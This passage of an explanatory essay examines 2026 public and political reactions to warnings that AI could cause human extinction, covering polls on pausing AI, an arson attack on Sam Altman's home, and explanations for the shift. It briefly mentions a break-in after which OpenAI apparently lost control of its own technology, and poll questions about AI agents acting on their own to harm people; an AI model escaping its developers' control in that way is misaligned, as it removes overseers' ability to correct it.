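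The companies' conduct gave people reason to be suspicious. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* notes that only weeks earlier, Altman and Musk had joined a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. Companies that warned of catastrophe were also pressing for a huge expansion of data centres.

Coxon answered the charge that such warnings are marketing by saying that he had given up money to speak. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what a marketing campaign would require. The effects on business were also odd for a marketing campaign. AI shares fell after the leaders' calls for restraint, Altman said that safety concerns would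 delay OpenAI's listing, and David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic's listing wait for an investigation.

This is fairly strong evidence that Coxon was sincere, and weaker evidence that the company heads were. An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts recruits or encourages rules that burden smaller rivals. Sincerity would not make the estimate correct. A listener who is certain that Hubinger means what he says must still decide how reliable well-informed people like him are.

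### What the public told pollsters

The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Respondents rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity on a scale from "almost certain" through "significant" and "moderate" to very low or none. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% rated it "moderate" or higher, according to irtafax (2026). In the United States, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to call destruction almost certain.

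The same poll offered one statement that AI is already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, and another that they should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a majority for a pause, but "about half" is more accurate.

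A poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, seems to show much stronger support. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 25% opposed the proposal and 68% supported it, as did 63% of Republicans.

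CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, had a similar result. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report on other polls that asked only about speed.

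| US poll, autumn 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
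| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right |

Support for a halt in these polls runs from 30% to 68%. The polls were only weeks apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the choices they offered. Respondents who wanted AI to slow down could choose that option in the Quinnipiac poll, but had to accept or reject a full pause in the Data for Progress poll. The description of the bill also mentioned safety rules, which are popular by themselves. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards even if they slow development. All the polls show that people prefer caution to speed, but they do not show that two thirds of voters prefer a ban on superintelligence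 to the alternatives.

### Why agreement in a poll is not urgency

In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk that AI destroys humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may expect other countries to go ahead regardless. Others may have used "moderate" to mean a very small risk, perhaps a 2% chance over centuries.

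Like the AI researchers, people asked about extinction can give answers that differ greatly from what worries them most. The truck driver the Associated Press interviewed about its poll mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, but he worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He added that he could do nothing to control AI, and people who feel powerless have little reason to treat even a large danger as urgent.

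In a June survey by Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That is high for a new issue, but the figure covers every worry about AI, not only extinction. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

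Worrying about extinction is also different from thinking it likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 and 29% of those aged 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but the two groups differed less about how likely it was. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that extinction warnings had produced little public demand for regulation, partly because people avoid reminders of death, and that campaigners should talk about more concrete harms. The reaction to Coxon's post shows that an extinction warning can attract enormous attention, but it doesn't refute this argument, because reading a post takes much less commitment than joining a campaign or changing a vote.

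### Extinction warnings and violence

Some people who believe that a company may soon kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI over a couple of years.

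PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Police also arrested two other people within 48 hours over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and Transformer's account does not link them to fears of extinction.

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear into political action. The article notes that people inside AI safety were quick to condemn the attack, while much of the applause online came from outsiders who seemed angry at billionaires. It adds that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

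Some campaigners have used reckless language. John Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety later hired him to lead its public engagement, but parted ways with him little more than two weeks afterwards, once clips of the remark surfaced. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down.

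A single attack is too little evidence to estimate how much extinction warnings raise the risk of violence, and the allegations about the suspect's motives may be incomplete. The possibility that warnings raise this risk is a good reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully and offer frightened people something lawful to do. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a true warning can reach an unstable person as easily as a false one. Even a very high estimate of extinction risk doesn't make violence reasonable. An attack on one executive would injure or kill people but remove almost none of the risk, because every company could continue its work. If research on other movements is a guide, it would also make a negative flank effect more likely.

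### Which explanations fit the evidence

New arguments explain little of the shift. Lichtenberg counts at least four similar earlier warnings from people at leading companies since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million, although he too wrote that the world was in peril.

A sudden change in public opinion does not fit the evidence either. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans already believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Data for Progress published its poll within about a day of Coxon's post, so most respondents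 had probably answered before they could have read the post. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Politicians and company heads seem to have moved towards an opinion that much of the public had already expressed in polls.

Lichtenberg favours the explanation that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive to warnings about extinction. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing. The timing fits, but Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as separate channels of hostility to AI. These polls do not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show whether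 those who turned against data centres were the ones who then took extinction more seriously.

The Hugging Face break-in probably helped too. Martin thinks it frightened many experts because OpenAI had effectively lost control of its own technology, and The Washington Times (2026) reports Coxon's view that such incidents had made agreements between US companies to slow down more viable. But *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in the same month as the break-in, with signatories far more senior than Coxon, and caused far less of a stir. An incident and a statement by important insiders were therefore not enough. Unlike that statement, Coxon's post spoke plainly of death, came from someone who had given up his job, and accused named companies. Luck in who shared it first may also have helped. With only one such post after the break-in, nobody can tell which of these factors mattered.

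The company heads provide the clearest evidence of people speaking because others had spoken. Amodei's rivals changed their public positions to agree with his essay within 24 hours. The evidence about the danger can hardly have changed in that time, but each of them could now call for restraint without being the only one to do so. They may have discussed it beforehand, which would make it coordination instead of a cascade.

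The influence of a radical flank is the hardest to judge. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence about a week before Coxon resigned, and a proposal to "pace" development looks mild next to a permanent ban. But the experiments suggest that radical goals without radical tactics do little to help moderates. Nobody has tested whether hearing about a ban makes people more willing to accept a slowdown of AI. A pollster could test this cheaply by describing the ban to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about a slowdown.
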